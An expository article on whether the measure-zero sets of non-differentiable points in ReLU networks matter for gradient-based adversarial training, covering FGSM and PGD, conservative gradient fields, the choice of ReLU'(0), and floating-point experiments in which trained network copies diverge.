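# Do measure-zero sets of non-smooth points matter for the adversarial robustness of gradient-trained networks?

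## What does it mean to ignore a set of measure zero?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody makes small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Neural networks that learn by following gradients usually lack this ability. The standard remedy, adversarial training, also follows gradients, but on the harmful inputs. Many networks, however, contain parts that have no gradient at certain points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) addresses this in Appendix A, where it uses Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum, to justify its training method. The theorem assumes that the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is continuously differentiable, meaning that its gradient exists everywhere and never jumps. Two standard components,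 ReLU units and max-pooling, break this assumption. The appendix argues in one sentence that the set of points where the assumption fails has measure zero, so in practice "we will never encounter the problematic points".

That sentence is correct for many purposes. Whether it holds for robustness depends on details it leaves out. To see which ones matter, we need to know how these networks are structured and what an attacker does to them.

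### Networks made of flat pieces

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes $\max(0, z)$. Its slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$, so at $z = 0$ it is continuous but has no derivative. A point like this is called a kink. Max-pooling, which replaces a block of numbers with the largest of them, has kinks where two entries tie for largest.

Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result (the pre-activation) through the ReLU. The weights and biases are the parameters, written $\theta$. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each of these steps is continuous and piecewise linear, so the function the network computes is too. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) defines a function as continuous piecewise linear if finitely many closed polyhedra cover its input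 space and the function is linear on each of them.

The pieces meet where some unit switches on or off. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) defines the boundary of a neuron as the set of inputs at which its pre-activation is zero, and the linear regions as the connected pieces left after removing all the boundaries. No unit switches inside a linear region. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) works through the example of a small network that computes exclusive-or on two inputs and divides the plane into three such regions.

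Crossing a boundary usually changes the slope of the output, but not always. For example, in $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z)$ both units switch at zero, but the output is $z$, which has no kink. So kinks can occur only at boundaries, but one has to check whether a given boundary has one.

### Two gradients, and what an attacker does with one of them

The loss on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. Training uses the gradient with respect to $\theta$ to determine how to change the parameters. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to $x$ to determine how to change the input. Backpropagation, the chain-rule algorithm that all deep-learning software uses, computes both gradients.

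An adversarial example is an input very close to a correctly classified one that the network gets wrong. To make "very close" precise, Mądry and colleagues fix a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes $\delta$. In their experiments an attacker may change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, and the resulting set of inputs around $x$ is the perturbation ball (with this way of measuring distance it is really a box). The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, makes a single move inside it:

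$$x + \varepsilon \, \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Every pixel goes up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss according to the gradient at $x$. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one moves the point back into the ball if it has left it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

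The attack starts at a random point of the ball, and an attacker can restart it as often as patience allows.

These attacks work very well on undefended networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

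Adversarial training replaces the ordinary goal of a low average loss by a low average of the worst loss in each ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The procedure alternates between searching for a $\delta$ that makes the loss large and updating the parameters. PGD does the search, which approximately solves the maximization, and then an ordinary training step updates the parameters as if $x + \delta$ were the original training image. The MNIST network trained this way kept 89.3% accuracy against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the best network reached 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD.

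The remark about measure zero concerns the second half of this procedure, the training step, which needs a parameter gradient. The theorem explains why that gradient points in the right direction, but it assumes a smooth loss. In the body of the paper, Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's exact assumptions fail and point to their experiments, in which the loss on adversarial inputs fell consistently during training. This is good evidence that the gradients were useful in those runs, but it doesn't show whether kinks were absent or were present and harmless, and it is little evidence of what a cleverer attacker might find later.

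### Sets without volume

A single point on a line has length zero because we can cover it with an interval as short as we like. Similarly, a line in a plane has area zero. We can cover each segment one unit long with a strip of width $\eta$ and area $\eta$, where $\eta$ is as small as we like. Sets that we can cover in this way have measure zero and are also called null sets. A surface in three-dimensional space is a null set too. Something holds almost everywhere if the points where it fails form a null set.

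Null sets can still be large in other respects. An infinite set of points on the line is null if we can list its points, because we can cover the first with an interval of length $\eta/2$, the second with $\eta/4$ and so on, for a total length of $\eta$, which can be as small as we like. The fractions can be listed, so they form a null set on the line, even though every interval, however short, contains some. Whether a set is null also depends on the space in which we measure it. The segment above has length one on its own line but area zero in the plane.

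We can ignore a null set when a random quantity has a density, because the quantity then has zero probability of landing in the set. That probability is the integral of the density over the set, and the integral over a null set is zero.

Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) recall Rademacher's theorem in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*: a function whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input has a derivative almost everywhere. A ReLU network with fixed parameters is such a function, so its kinks form a null set in input space, however the parameters were obtained.

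A network with two hidden units is enough to see how this plays out:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.3) + \text{ReLU}(0.3 - x) = |x - 0.3|.$$

The slope is $-1$ to the left of 0.3 and $+1$ to the right, with a kink at 0.3. If we draw $x$ uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, the probability of landing within $\eta$ of the kink is $2\eta$. This goes to zero as $\eta$ does, so the probability of hitting 0.3 exactly is zero. The average slope over the interval is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, whatever value we assign to the undefined slope at 0.3.

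If every $x$ has a perturbation ball of radius 0.1, the ball contains the kink whenever $x$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, which happens with probability 0.2. In each of those balls, $f$ is smallest at the kink, so an attacker who wants a small output would move $x$ there. The zero probability of hitting the kink applies only to the randomly drawn centre of the ball, and the attacker can choose any other point in it.

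### Which space?

The sentence in the appendix doesn't specify which space the set of measure zero is in. If we replace the constant 0.3 with an adjustable parameter $b$, the network computes $|x - b|$. In the plane of all pairs $(x, b)$, the kinks form the diagonal $x = b$. If we fix $b$ and vary the input, there is a kink at one input. If we fix the training inputs at, for example, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 and vary $b$, there are kinks at three values of $b$.

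The theorem that Mądry and colleagues wanted to use is about smoothness in the parameters. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) considers a network with biases, a finite set of training data and the hinge loss, which is itself a ReLU of the network's score. It proves that the parameters at which some unit, or the loss, is exactly at its threshold for some training example form a set of measure zero. This is because being at the threshold forces one bias to equal a particular function of the other parameters, and the graph of a function has no volume.

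A statement about one space doesn't automatically carry over to the other. Take a unit without a bias, $\text{ReLU}(wx)$. The input $x = 0$ is one point on the line, but at that input the unit sits at its threshold for every weight $w$ there is. (Its output is then zero regardless of $w$, so in this case the gradient in $w$ exists anyway.)

### Which defect?

Mądry and colleagues write of a "set of discontinuities", where the gradient jumps but the loss is continuous. Unlike the loss, a classifier that returns one of several labels is itself discontinuous unless it returns the same label for every input, as Zhou and colleagues prove. This is because a connected space, such as a cube of possible images, can't be split into separate open sets, one for each label.

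The kinks in a network's output need not be where its label jumps. Suppose the small network above, with $b$ back at 0.3, labels $x$ "near" when $f(x) < 0.1$ and "far" otherwise. The label jumps at 0.2 and 0.4, where $f$ is differentiable. It does not change at the kink, since it is "near" there and on both sides. Both sets have measure zero in this example, and Zhou and colleagues note that the set of points where the label changes typically does. An argument for ignoring the kinks still does not apply to the jumps.

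Whether the network is wrong at an input depends on the correct answer as well as on the network. If we change the rule so that the network answers "near" only when $f(x) = 0$, and "far" is the correct answer everywhere, then the network errs only at 0.3. Testing at random inputs has probability zero of finding this error, but an attacker who may move $x$ by 0.1 can reach it from anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The example is artificial, since it relies on an exact tie with the threshold, but it shows that a null set of errors and a null set of kinks need separate arguments, because a missing gradient only complicates computing gradients, while a wrong answer is the attacker's goal.

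### Which distribution?

Saying that we "never encounter" a set of measure zero is a claim about probability, so it requires a distribution. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) assume that the data have a density and study averages over the data. Under those conditions, they are right to call the points without a derivative inconsequential for their results.

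Kinks in a space of $n$ dimensions have measure zero because they have no volume, but they do have an $(n-1)$-dimensional area, like a wall in a room. Patel and Montúfar's main quantity, the local complexity, measures how much of this area lies near the data. They add a little random noise to the biases, take the expected area of kinks in a tiny ball around an input, divide by the volume of the ball and average over the data. Local complexity can differ greatly between two networks even though the kinks of both have measure zero, and an attacker has more kinks within reach in the network with more kink area near the data.

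Real data can violate the assumption that inputs have a density. A pixel in an ordinary digital image takes one of 256 values, each with positive probability, so if there is a kink at one of those values, inputs will land exactly on it with positive probability. Computers can also represent only finitely many numbers. Together these numbers form a set of measure zero, so a theorem that holds almost everywhere could in principle fail at every one of them.

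An attacker's choice of input is even further from a uniform draw. If no component of the input gradient is zero, FGSM moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ and so always ends at a corner of the box around $x$. A uniform draw from the box would land on a corner with probability zero, because there are only finitely many.

Training can move a network's parameters toward a null set. Laurent and von Brecht prove that every local minimum of their loss lies in the null set of kinks, unless the loss is constant in the region around it or next to it. The small network, with $b$ adjustable, illustrates both cases. Suppose training minimizes the average output on the inputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The best value is the median, $b = 0.3$, which is one of the three kinks. With a fourth input at 0.9, every $b$ between 0.3 and 0.8 is equally good, so the loss is constant there.

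Yet the best point can lie in the null set without the algorithm ever landing on it. With the three inputs, if gradient descent starts at $b = 0.505$ and the learning rate makes each step 0.01 long, $b$ decreases to 0.305, crosses the kink at 0.3 to reach 0.295, and then alternates between these two values for as long as the algorithm runs. If it starts at 0.5 instead, it lands on 0.3 in exact arithmetic.

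## Why can training usually ignore parameters where the loss has a kink?

Gradient descent that jumps back and forth across a kink, as in the last example, never needs a slope at the kink itself. If an algorithm does land there, backpropagation has to return some number. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used software libraries, set the slope of ReLU at zero, $\text{ReLU}'(0)$, to 0. Any value between 0 and 1 would be defensible, because a line with that slope through the corner of the graph stays on or below the graph. But backpropagation combines these values with the chain rule, and the result can be wrong even where the network as a whole has no kink.

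### A straight line with slope zero

The function $f(w) = \text{ReLU}(w) - \text{ReLU}(-w)$ equals $w$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The chain rule computes the slope as $\text{ReLU}'(w) + \text{ReLU}'(-w)$. When $w$ is not zero, one of these terms is 1 and the other is 0, so the sum is correct. At $w = 0$ both terms are 0 by convention, so backpropagation returns 0 instead of 1. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) credits the example to Kakade and Lee (2018).

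An error like this could stop training. Suppose we minimize $\frac{1}{2}(f(w) - 1)^2$, starting at $w = 0$. The true gradient is $-1$, so gradient descent should move $w$ toward the minimum at 1, but backpropagation returns 0 and $w$ never moves.

A different convention for the slope of ReLU at zero doesn't solve the problem. If we set $\text{ReLU}'(0) = s$, the computed slope of $f$ at zero is $2s$, which is right only for $s = \frac{1}{2}$. The function $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(w)) - \text{ReLU}(w)$ is zero for every $w$, but its computed slope at zero is $s^2 - s$, which is right only for $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, so no value of $s$ works for both functions.

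Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, wrote ReLU in three equivalent ways, as $\text{ReLU}(t)$, as $\text{ReLU}(-t) + t$, and as the average of the two. TensorFlow returned slopes of 0, 1 and $\frac{1}{2}$ for them at $t = 0$. Subtracting the first version from the second gives a program that always outputs zero but has a computed slope of 1 at $t = 0$. We can shift this program to any point and add a multiple of it to any other program, which changes the computed slope there by any amount without changing the function. The slope that backpropagation returns therefore depends on how the function is written, so no theorem can guarantee that it is correct everywhere for all programs.

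### Errors that disappear when we integrate

The computed slope of $f$ is wrong at only one point. Integrating it from $-1$ to $1$ still gives 2, the amount by which $f$ increases, because a single point contributes nothing to an integral. Bolte and Pauwels build a theory of backpropagation on this observation in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (2019).

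They attach to each parameter vector $\theta$ a set $D(\theta)$ of vectors, which we can think of as the answers we are willing to accept as a gradient. $D$ is a conservative field for a loss $L$ if every accepted answer correctly predicts how the loss changes along a path. More precisely, for any reasonable path $\theta(t)$ and at almost every time $t$,

$$\frac{d}{dt} L(\theta(t)) = \langle v, \dot\theta(t) \rangle \quad \text{for every } v \in D(\theta(t)),$$

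where $\dot\theta$ is the velocity along the path and the angle brackets denote the inner product. (There are also technical conditions. The sets must be non-empty, closed and bounded, and a limit of accepted answers at nearby points must be an accepted answer too.) The name comes from physics, where a force field is conservative if the total work around any closed loop is zero.

For the function $f$ above, we can accept only the answer 1 away from zero, and either 0 or 1 at zero. The formula gives the right change along a path whichever answer we use at zero, because a path that crosses zero is there only for an instant and a path that stays there has no velocity.

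With several parameters, a path can run along a surface of kinks for some time, and then not every value is acceptable as the gradient there. Take the loss $\text{ReLU}(w_1) + w_2$, whose kinks form the line $w_1 = 0$. On this line backpropagation returns $(s, 1)$, where $s$ is the value chosen for the derivative of ReLU at zero. The second component is the correct slope along the line. The first is arbitrary, but it matters only for a path that leaves the line. Bolte and Pauwels prove that the same pattern holds for the functions used in machine learning. The parameter space splits into finitely many smooth pieces of various dimensions, and every acceptable vector gives the correct slope along the piece it lies on, so any error is perpendicular to that piece. A piece of full dimension has no perpendicular directions, so the only acceptable vector there is the gradient.

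Conservative fields are useful because they obey the chain rule. Multiplying a conservative field for an outer function by one for an inner function gives a conservative field for the composition. Backpropagation only does such multiplications and additions, so its output always belongs to a conservative field for the loss. The Clarke subdifferential, an older notion of a generalized gradient, lacks this property. It is the convex hull of all limits of gradients at nearby differentiable points, which for ReLU at zero is the interval from 0 to 1. For $f$ at zero it contains only the correct slope 1, but applying the chain rule to the two ReLUs gives every number between 0 and 2.

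The main reason training can ignore kinks is a theorem that the loss is differentiable, and backpropagation returns its true gradient, outside a finite union of smooth surfaces, each of lower dimension than the parameter space. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) states this for ReLU networks. Its version covers any architecture that combines ReLU with ordinary arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, which includes max-pooling because $\max(x, y) = \text{ReLU}(x - y) + y$. The theorem holds for any real value of $\text{ReLU}'(0)$, including values outside the interval from 0 to 1.

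Each ReLU has a kink at only one point, but randomly chosen weights can still put its input there because, as Bolte and Pauwels point out, an inner function may send all its inputs to the kink of the next one. For example, the network $\text{ReLU}(w_2 \, \text{ReLU}(w_1))$ has two weights and no biases. Whenever $w_1$ is negative, the inner ReLU outputs 0, so the input to the outer one is 0, which is its kink, whatever $w_2$ is. Backpropagation therefore uses the arbitrary value $\text{ReLU}'(0)$ on half of the parameter plane.

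Backpropagation still computes the correct gradient there. The network outputs 0 on this whole half-plane, so the true gradient is zero. To get the derivative in $w_2$, backpropagation multiplies $\text{ReLU}'(0)$ by the inner ReLU's output. To get the derivative in $w_1$, it multiplies $\text{ReLU}'(0)$ by $w_2$ and the inner ReLU's slope. That output and slope are both zero, so both derivatives are zero whatever value we choose for $\text{ReLU}'(0)$. We therefore can't justify the theorem by saying that units are hardly ever at zero, because they can be at zero on a set with positive volume. The theorem guarantees that the arbitrary values cancel on almost all of that set.

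The theorem depends on networks being built from a finite number of well-behaved pieces. Bolte and Pauwels note that a typical function with bounded slopes, in a precise mathematical sense of "typical", has no conservative field.

### Why both the start and the step size should be random

Parameters drawn at random from a distribution with a density avoid the measure-zero set where backpropagation is wrong, with probability 1. Training draws only the initial parameters this way. It computes the later ones, whose distribution may not have a density, so the same argument doesn't guarantee that they avoid the set.

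Bertoin and colleagues consider ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small group of training examples, a mini-batch $B_k$, for each update:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \gamma \, \frac{\alpha_k}{|B_k|} \sum_{i \in B_k} \text{backprop}_s \, L(\theta_k, x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is a schedule of learning rates, $\gamma$ scales the whole schedule, and $\text{backprop}_s$ is backpropagation with $\text{ReLU}'(0) = s$. If we draw $\theta_0$ uniformly from a box and $\gamma$ uniformly from a bounded interval, then with probability one, every $s$ gives the same entire sequence of parameters as $s = 0$. This holds for any sequence of mini-batches, but it assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide.

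The start is random to exclude cases like the one at the end of the last section, where one particular start led exactly to a kink.

The step size matters too. Suppose the earlier network, $f(w) = \text{ReLU}(w) - \text{ReLU}(-w)$, is trained on two examples with the same input but the labels 0 and 1, using half the squared error as the loss and one example per update. Away from $w = 0$, the gradient is $w$ on the first example and $w - 1$ on the second. If the step size is exactly 1, an update on the first example takes any $w$ to $w - w = 0$, the single point where backpropagation is wrong.

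What happens next depends on the convention, even if $w$ started at a random value. At $w = 0$ the computed gradient on the second example is $-2s$, so the next update on that example takes $w$ to $2s$. With $s = 1$, $w$ jumps to 2. With $s = 0$, it stays at 0 forever, although the average loss is lowest at $\frac{1}{2}$.

If the step size $\gamma$ is not 1, the two updates take $w$ to $(1 - \gamma)w$ and to $(1 - \gamma)w + \gamma$. Both are one-to-one, so for a given order of examples, at most one starting point reaches 0 after exactly one update, at most one after exactly two, and so on. These starting points form a countable set, which has measure zero, so a random start avoids them all with probability 1.

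The general proof, by Bolte and Pauwels, has the same structure. On each smooth piece $g$ of the loss, an update takes $\theta$ to $\theta - \gamma \nabla g(\theta)$. This compresses a small region to zero volume only if $1/\gamma$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of $g$, meaning that the curvature in some direction is exactly $1/\gamma$. In the example the curvature is 1 everywhere, so $\gamma = 1$ causes this compression everywhere. Usually the curvature varies from place to place and equals $1/\gamma$ only on a lower-dimensional set. Bolte and Pauwels prove that this fails for only finitely many step sizes. For all other step sizes, the points that one update sends into a null set also form a null set. We can then work backward from the bad parameters, one update at a time. The starting points that ever lead to them form a countable union of null sets, which is also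 null.

In practice people draw the initial weights at random but choose round numbers for the step size, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular step size, such as 0.1, is safe. But only an exact coincidence between the step size and the curvature would cause trouble, and the example had to be rather contrived to produce one.

The theorem does not directly cover adversarial training, which changes the training images after every update, but the argument appears to extend to it. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so an attack with a fixed number of steps can produce only finitely many images from a given starting point, and each image gives a loss of the kind the theorem covers. The proof already excludes every initialization of the network that leads to a problematic point under any order of updates, including an order that an attack picks during training. So in exact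 arithmetic, the claim by Mądry and colleagues that training never meets the problematic points seems to hold with probability one for the loss on the images that the attack has found. Whether following the gradient of that loss also reduces the worst loss in the ball is a separate question.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Training can converge to a kink even if it never uses a wrong gradient, because a sequence can avoid a set at every step and still converge to a point in it. The best parameters may also lie on a kink.

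For smooth functions, we hope gradient descent approaches a critical point, where the gradient is zero. For functions with kinks, the usual replacement is a Clarke critical point, where the Clarke subdifferential contains zero. Backpropagation creates artificial critical points, such as $w = 0$ for the function $f$, where it can return zero although the true slope is 1. Bolte and Pauwels show that these artificial points form finitely many connected sets of lower dimension, that the function is constant on each set, and that none of the points is a local minimum or maximum.

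Their convergence theorem has two parts. Both assume that the parameters stay bounded during training and that the learning rates shrink faster than $1/\log k$, as $1/\sqrt{k}$ does. The first part shows that, for every starting point, the loss converges and the parameters can accumulate only at critical points, which may be artificial. The second part rules out the artificial ones for almost every starting point and almost every scaling of the learning rates, by the argument about random draws above.

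Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018) had already analysed stochastic subgradient methods on the same broad class of functions. Bolte and Pauwels explain that their own analysis differs because it doesn't assume access to true subgradients, which backpropagation may fail to provide. Their argument for avoiding artificial points follows Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman (2020), who study stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size.

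These guarantees are weaker than one might want from training. A Clarke critical point can be a bad place to stop. For instance, 0 is a Clarke critical point of $-|w|$ because the slopes on either side are 1 and $-1$, but it is the function's maximum. The theorem gives no speed of convergence, and it assumes that the parameters stay bounded. It also needs learning rates that add up to infinity, although its statement doesn't list this condition. If we minimize $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ from $w = 1$ with the rates $\frac{1}{4}, \frac{1}{9}, \frac{1}{16}, \dots$, then $w$ converges to $\frac{1}{2}$, where the function has no critical point of any kind. Training with a smooth loss has most of these limitations too, and the theorem shows that, with probability one, the convention for $\text{ReLU}'(0)$ doesn't make things worse in the long run.

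### A separate bias for every unit

The results so far allow backpropagation to be wrong on a null set. Lee and colleagues show, without assuming any randomness, that this set is empty for many networks. If every unit has its own bias, then for any fixed input, backpropagation returns the correct gradient of the output with respect to the parameters wherever the network is differentiable in them.

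The bias matters because it lets us move one unit across its kink on its own. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is zero, and the network's output responds to this unit's output at rate $a$. Raising the unit's bias slightly changes the network's output at rate $a$, while lowering it keeps the unit off and changes nothing. If $a$ is not zero, these two rates differ and the network has a kink. So if the network is differentiable there, $a$ must be zero, and backpropagation multiplies the arbitrary value $\text{ReLU}'(0)$ by zero.

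The function $f$ escapes this argument because its two units share the parameter $w$ and always switch together. We can add biases to get

$$\text{ReLU}(w + b_1) - \text{ReLU}(-w + b_2).$$

At $w = b_1 = b_2 = 0$ this network does have a kink, which appears when $b_1$ alone varies. Backpropagation with $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$ still returns zero for all three slopes, but this is no longer a mistake, because zero is a limit of true gradients at nearby points. When $w$ is zero and both biases are slightly negative, both units are off and the true gradient is zero.

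Lee and colleagues prove that backpropagation returns a Clarke subderivative, an element of the Clarke subdifferential, at the kinks of a network with separate biases, provided that $\text{ReLU}'(0)$ is set to 0 or 1, the two slopes ReLU has near zero. This can fail without biases. For $\text{ReLU}(w) - \frac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(-w)$ at $w = 0$, the Clarke subdifferential is the interval from $\frac{1}{2}$ to 1, but backpropagation with $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$ returns 0.

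However, a Clarke subderivative is not necessarily useful for training. In the network with two biases, gradient descent that starts with all three parameters at zero and aims for an output of 1 remains stuck, as it did without biases. The only difference is that it is now at the edge of a region where the network really is flat.

The same work gives a fast test for kinks. A network with separate biases is non-differentiable at given parameters exactly when some unit is at its kink and backpropagation computes a non-zero rate $a$ for that unit. According to Lee and colleagues, testing for differentiability is NP-hard for networks in general, so nobody knows an efficient method and there probably isn't one.

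These results don't cover many practical networks. Convolutional layers, the standard choice for images, don't fit the assumptions because they use one bias for many units. Max-pooling and connections that skip over a ReLU don't fit them either. The current proof of the theorem about correct gradients also doesn't extend easily from one training example to a loss over several. For such networks we have to rely on the theorems that hold almost everywhere.

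### The attacker's gradient

The results of Lee and colleagues are about the parameter gradient. An attacker uses the input gradient and cannot change a unit's bias to separate that unit from the others. Suppose both biases in the two-bias network are zero after training. As a function of the input, with $x$ in place of $w$, the network is $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and backpropagation again returns 0 at $x = 0$, where the true slope is 1. The biases make the parameter gradient acceptable at this point but do not correct the input gradient.

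The theorem about conservative fields also covers input gradients, since it applies to any function built from the permitted pieces, whichever variables we differentiate. With the parameters fixed, backpropagation therefore returns the true input gradient at almost every input. The argument about random draws is less helpful here because PGD projects back into the perturbation ball. If the attack's steps are at least $2\varepsilon$ long and no component of the gradient is zero, a single step with projection takes every starting point in the ball to one of its corners. This maps a positive volume to finitely many points, as the step size of 1 did in the training example, but here it happens for a whole range of step sizes rather than a single value.

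## When does training meet such parameters anyway?

The claim that training never uses a wrong gradient assumes exact arithmetic and random initialization. But computers round, and programmers can set some initial parameters to fixed values. Even when both assumptions hold, minimizing the loss can move the parameters toward a kink.

### Two copies that separate at iteration 65

Bertoin and colleagues tested the prediction by training two copies of a fully connected network on MNIST, with hidden layers of 2,000 and 128 units. Both copies started from the same random weights and used the same mini-batches of 128 images in the same order, but one used $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$ and the other $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 1$. The theorem requires a random step size, so they drew it from between 0.01 and 0.012. In exact arithmetic, the two copies should remain identical with probability one.

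With 32-bit numbers, the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the copies were identical until iteration 65. Then the sum of the absolute differences between their weights jumped from exactly zero to more than one, and it kept growing. The jump happened because some unit in the first hidden layer had a pre-activation of exactly zero at that iteration. A third copy, which also used 0, stayed identical to the first, so the software had no other source of randomness. Accumulating rounding errors would have caused a gradual drift from the first iteration, not a sudden jump. When Bertoin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-bit numbers, the copies stayed identical for many passes through the data.

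Rounding can make a pre-activation exactly zero. A pre-activation is a sum of hundreds of terms, and the computer rounds the running total to about seven significant digits after each addition. When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the result is a multiple of some small spacing, so it is either exactly zero or at least that spacing away from zero. Being small isn't enough to make a pre-activation zero, because a 32-bit floating-point number can be as small as $10^{-38}$.

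We can roughly estimate how often this should happen. Suppose the spacing is $10^{-8}$ (it depends on the size of the numbers in the sum) and the pre-activations have a density of about one near zero. Each is then exactly zero with probability $10^{-8}$. A mini-batch produces $128 \times 2000 = 256{,}000$ pre-activations in the first hidden layer, so we should expect an exact zero about once in 400 iterations, slightly less than one pass through MNIST. With 64-bit numbers, the spacing is about 500 million times finer, so exact zeros should be about 500 million times rarer. With 16-bit numbers, it is about 8,000 times coarser, so every mini-batch should contain about 20 exact zeros.

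Bertoin and colleagues also estimated the size of the bifurcation zone, the set of weights at which the choice between $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$ and $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 1$ changes the computed gradient for at least one training image. They drew 1,000 sets of initial weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and ran each through all of MNIST. All of the draws fell in the zone with 16-bit numbers, 40% with 32-bit numbers and none with 64-bit numbers, with a margin of error of five percentage points. The zone grew with the network's width and depth and with the number of training images. At 64 bits, no draws fell in the zone even with layers of 1,024 units.

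The 40% includes every draw in which even one of 60,000 images makes a difference. For any given weights, few mini-batches do. Bertoin and colleagues report that 0.05% of mini-batches are affected at 16 bits and 0.0002% at 32 bits. The 32-bit figure can't be right if the 40% is. If 40% of the draws have at least one affected mini-batch, the share of affected mini-batches is at least $0.4/60{,}000$, or about 0.0007%, even with one image per mini-batch, and larger mini-batches would raise this minimum. The true share is probably still a fraction of a percent.

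Where the two gradients differed, however, the median difference at 32 bits was 25 times as long as the gradient computed with $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$. This is surprisingly large for a change that can come from a single unit on a single image.

### A program that is wrong at every machine number

The numbers that a computer can store form a null set, so backpropagation could be correct almost everywhere and still be wrong at all of them. Lee and colleagues construct a program for which this happens. A slightly simpler version uses the same idea. Let $\mathbb{M}$ be the set of machine numbers, and consider

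$$P(x) = x + \kappa \sum_{c \in \mathbb{M}} \big[ \text{ReLU}(x - c) - \text{ReLU}(c - x) - (x - c) \big].$$

Each bracket is zero for every $x$, so $P(x) = x$ and the true slope is 1. But with $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$, the computed slope of a bracket is $-1$ at $x = c$, as we saw in the last section. Every machine number equals exactly one of the $c$'s, so the computed slope of $P$ is $1 - \kappa$ at every machine number. With $\kappa = 2$ this slope is $-1$, so gradient descent always moves in the wrong direction.

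No ordinary network looks like this. With 32-bit numbers the sum has about four billion terms and twice as many ReLUs. Lee and colleagues prove that the number of ReLUs is what matters. Their theorem is about a network in which every unit has its own bias, and a single input. We can write a unit's pre-activation as its bias plus something that depends only on the other parameters. If we hold the other parameters fixed, at most one value of the bias makes the sum exactly zero. The bias can take $|\mathbb{M}|$ values, so the unit is at its kink for at most a fraction $1/|\mathbb{M}|$ of all possible parameter vectors. Adding this up over $n$ ReLUs gives

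$$\frac{\text{parameter vectors where the network has a kink}}{\text{all machine-representable parameter vectors}} \le \frac{n}{|\mathbb{M}|}.$$

For some networks the fraction is at least half of this bound, so the bound can't be made much tighter in general. Lee and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for fully connected and convolutional layers without separate biases. There it also covers parameters where the network is differentiable but backpropagation returns the wrong gradient.

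For a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, the bound is $10^6/2^{32}$, or about 0.0002. With 16-bit numbers there are only 65,536 possible values, so the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. It already reaches 1 for a network with 65,536 ReLUs, which is not very large.

For several inputs, we multiply the bound by the number of inputs. Bertoin and colleagues' network has 768 ReLUs, so for 60,000 images the bound is $60{,}000 \times 768/2^{32}$, or about 1%, well below the 40% they found.

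Lee and colleagues explain that their theorem assumes the computer calculates the gradient without rounding errors. The parameters are machine numbers, but the products and sums are exact. The exact product of two 32-bit numbers has about twice as many digits as either number, so an exact sum of such products will hardly ever equal the negative of a 32-bit bias. Rounding moves the sum onto the same coarse grid as the bias, which makes exact cancellation much more likely. This fits the observation that the zone disappeared in 64-bit computation.

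The two results also weight the parameters differently. The bound counts every machine number equally, including the very large and the very small ones, whereas networks start with weights from a short interval. If we draw a bias uniformly from between $-\frac{1}{8}$ and $\frac{1}{8}$, half the probability falls on the $2^{24}$ machine numbers whose size is between $\frac{1}{16}$ and $\frac{1}{8}$. Each of these has a probability of about $2^{-25}$, which is 128 times $2^{-32}$. With this probability in place of $1/|\mathbb{M}|$, the bound of 1% rises above 100%. So the theorem is compatible with 40%, but it gives little assurance about networks trained from a standard initialization.

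Lee and colleagues' program is an existence proof, and they did not study its effect on robustness. In principle, a defender could apply it to the input instead of the parameters to mislead an attacker. An ordinary pixel has 256 possible values, so 512 ReLUs per pixel would make the computed input gradient wrong at every stored image. This would be a poor defence because PGD starts from a random point in the perturbation ball, which usually isn't a stored image.

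### Does it matter for the trained network?

After iteration 65 the two copies were different networks, but this alone doesn't make either of them worse. Two runs that start from different random weights also end with different weights.

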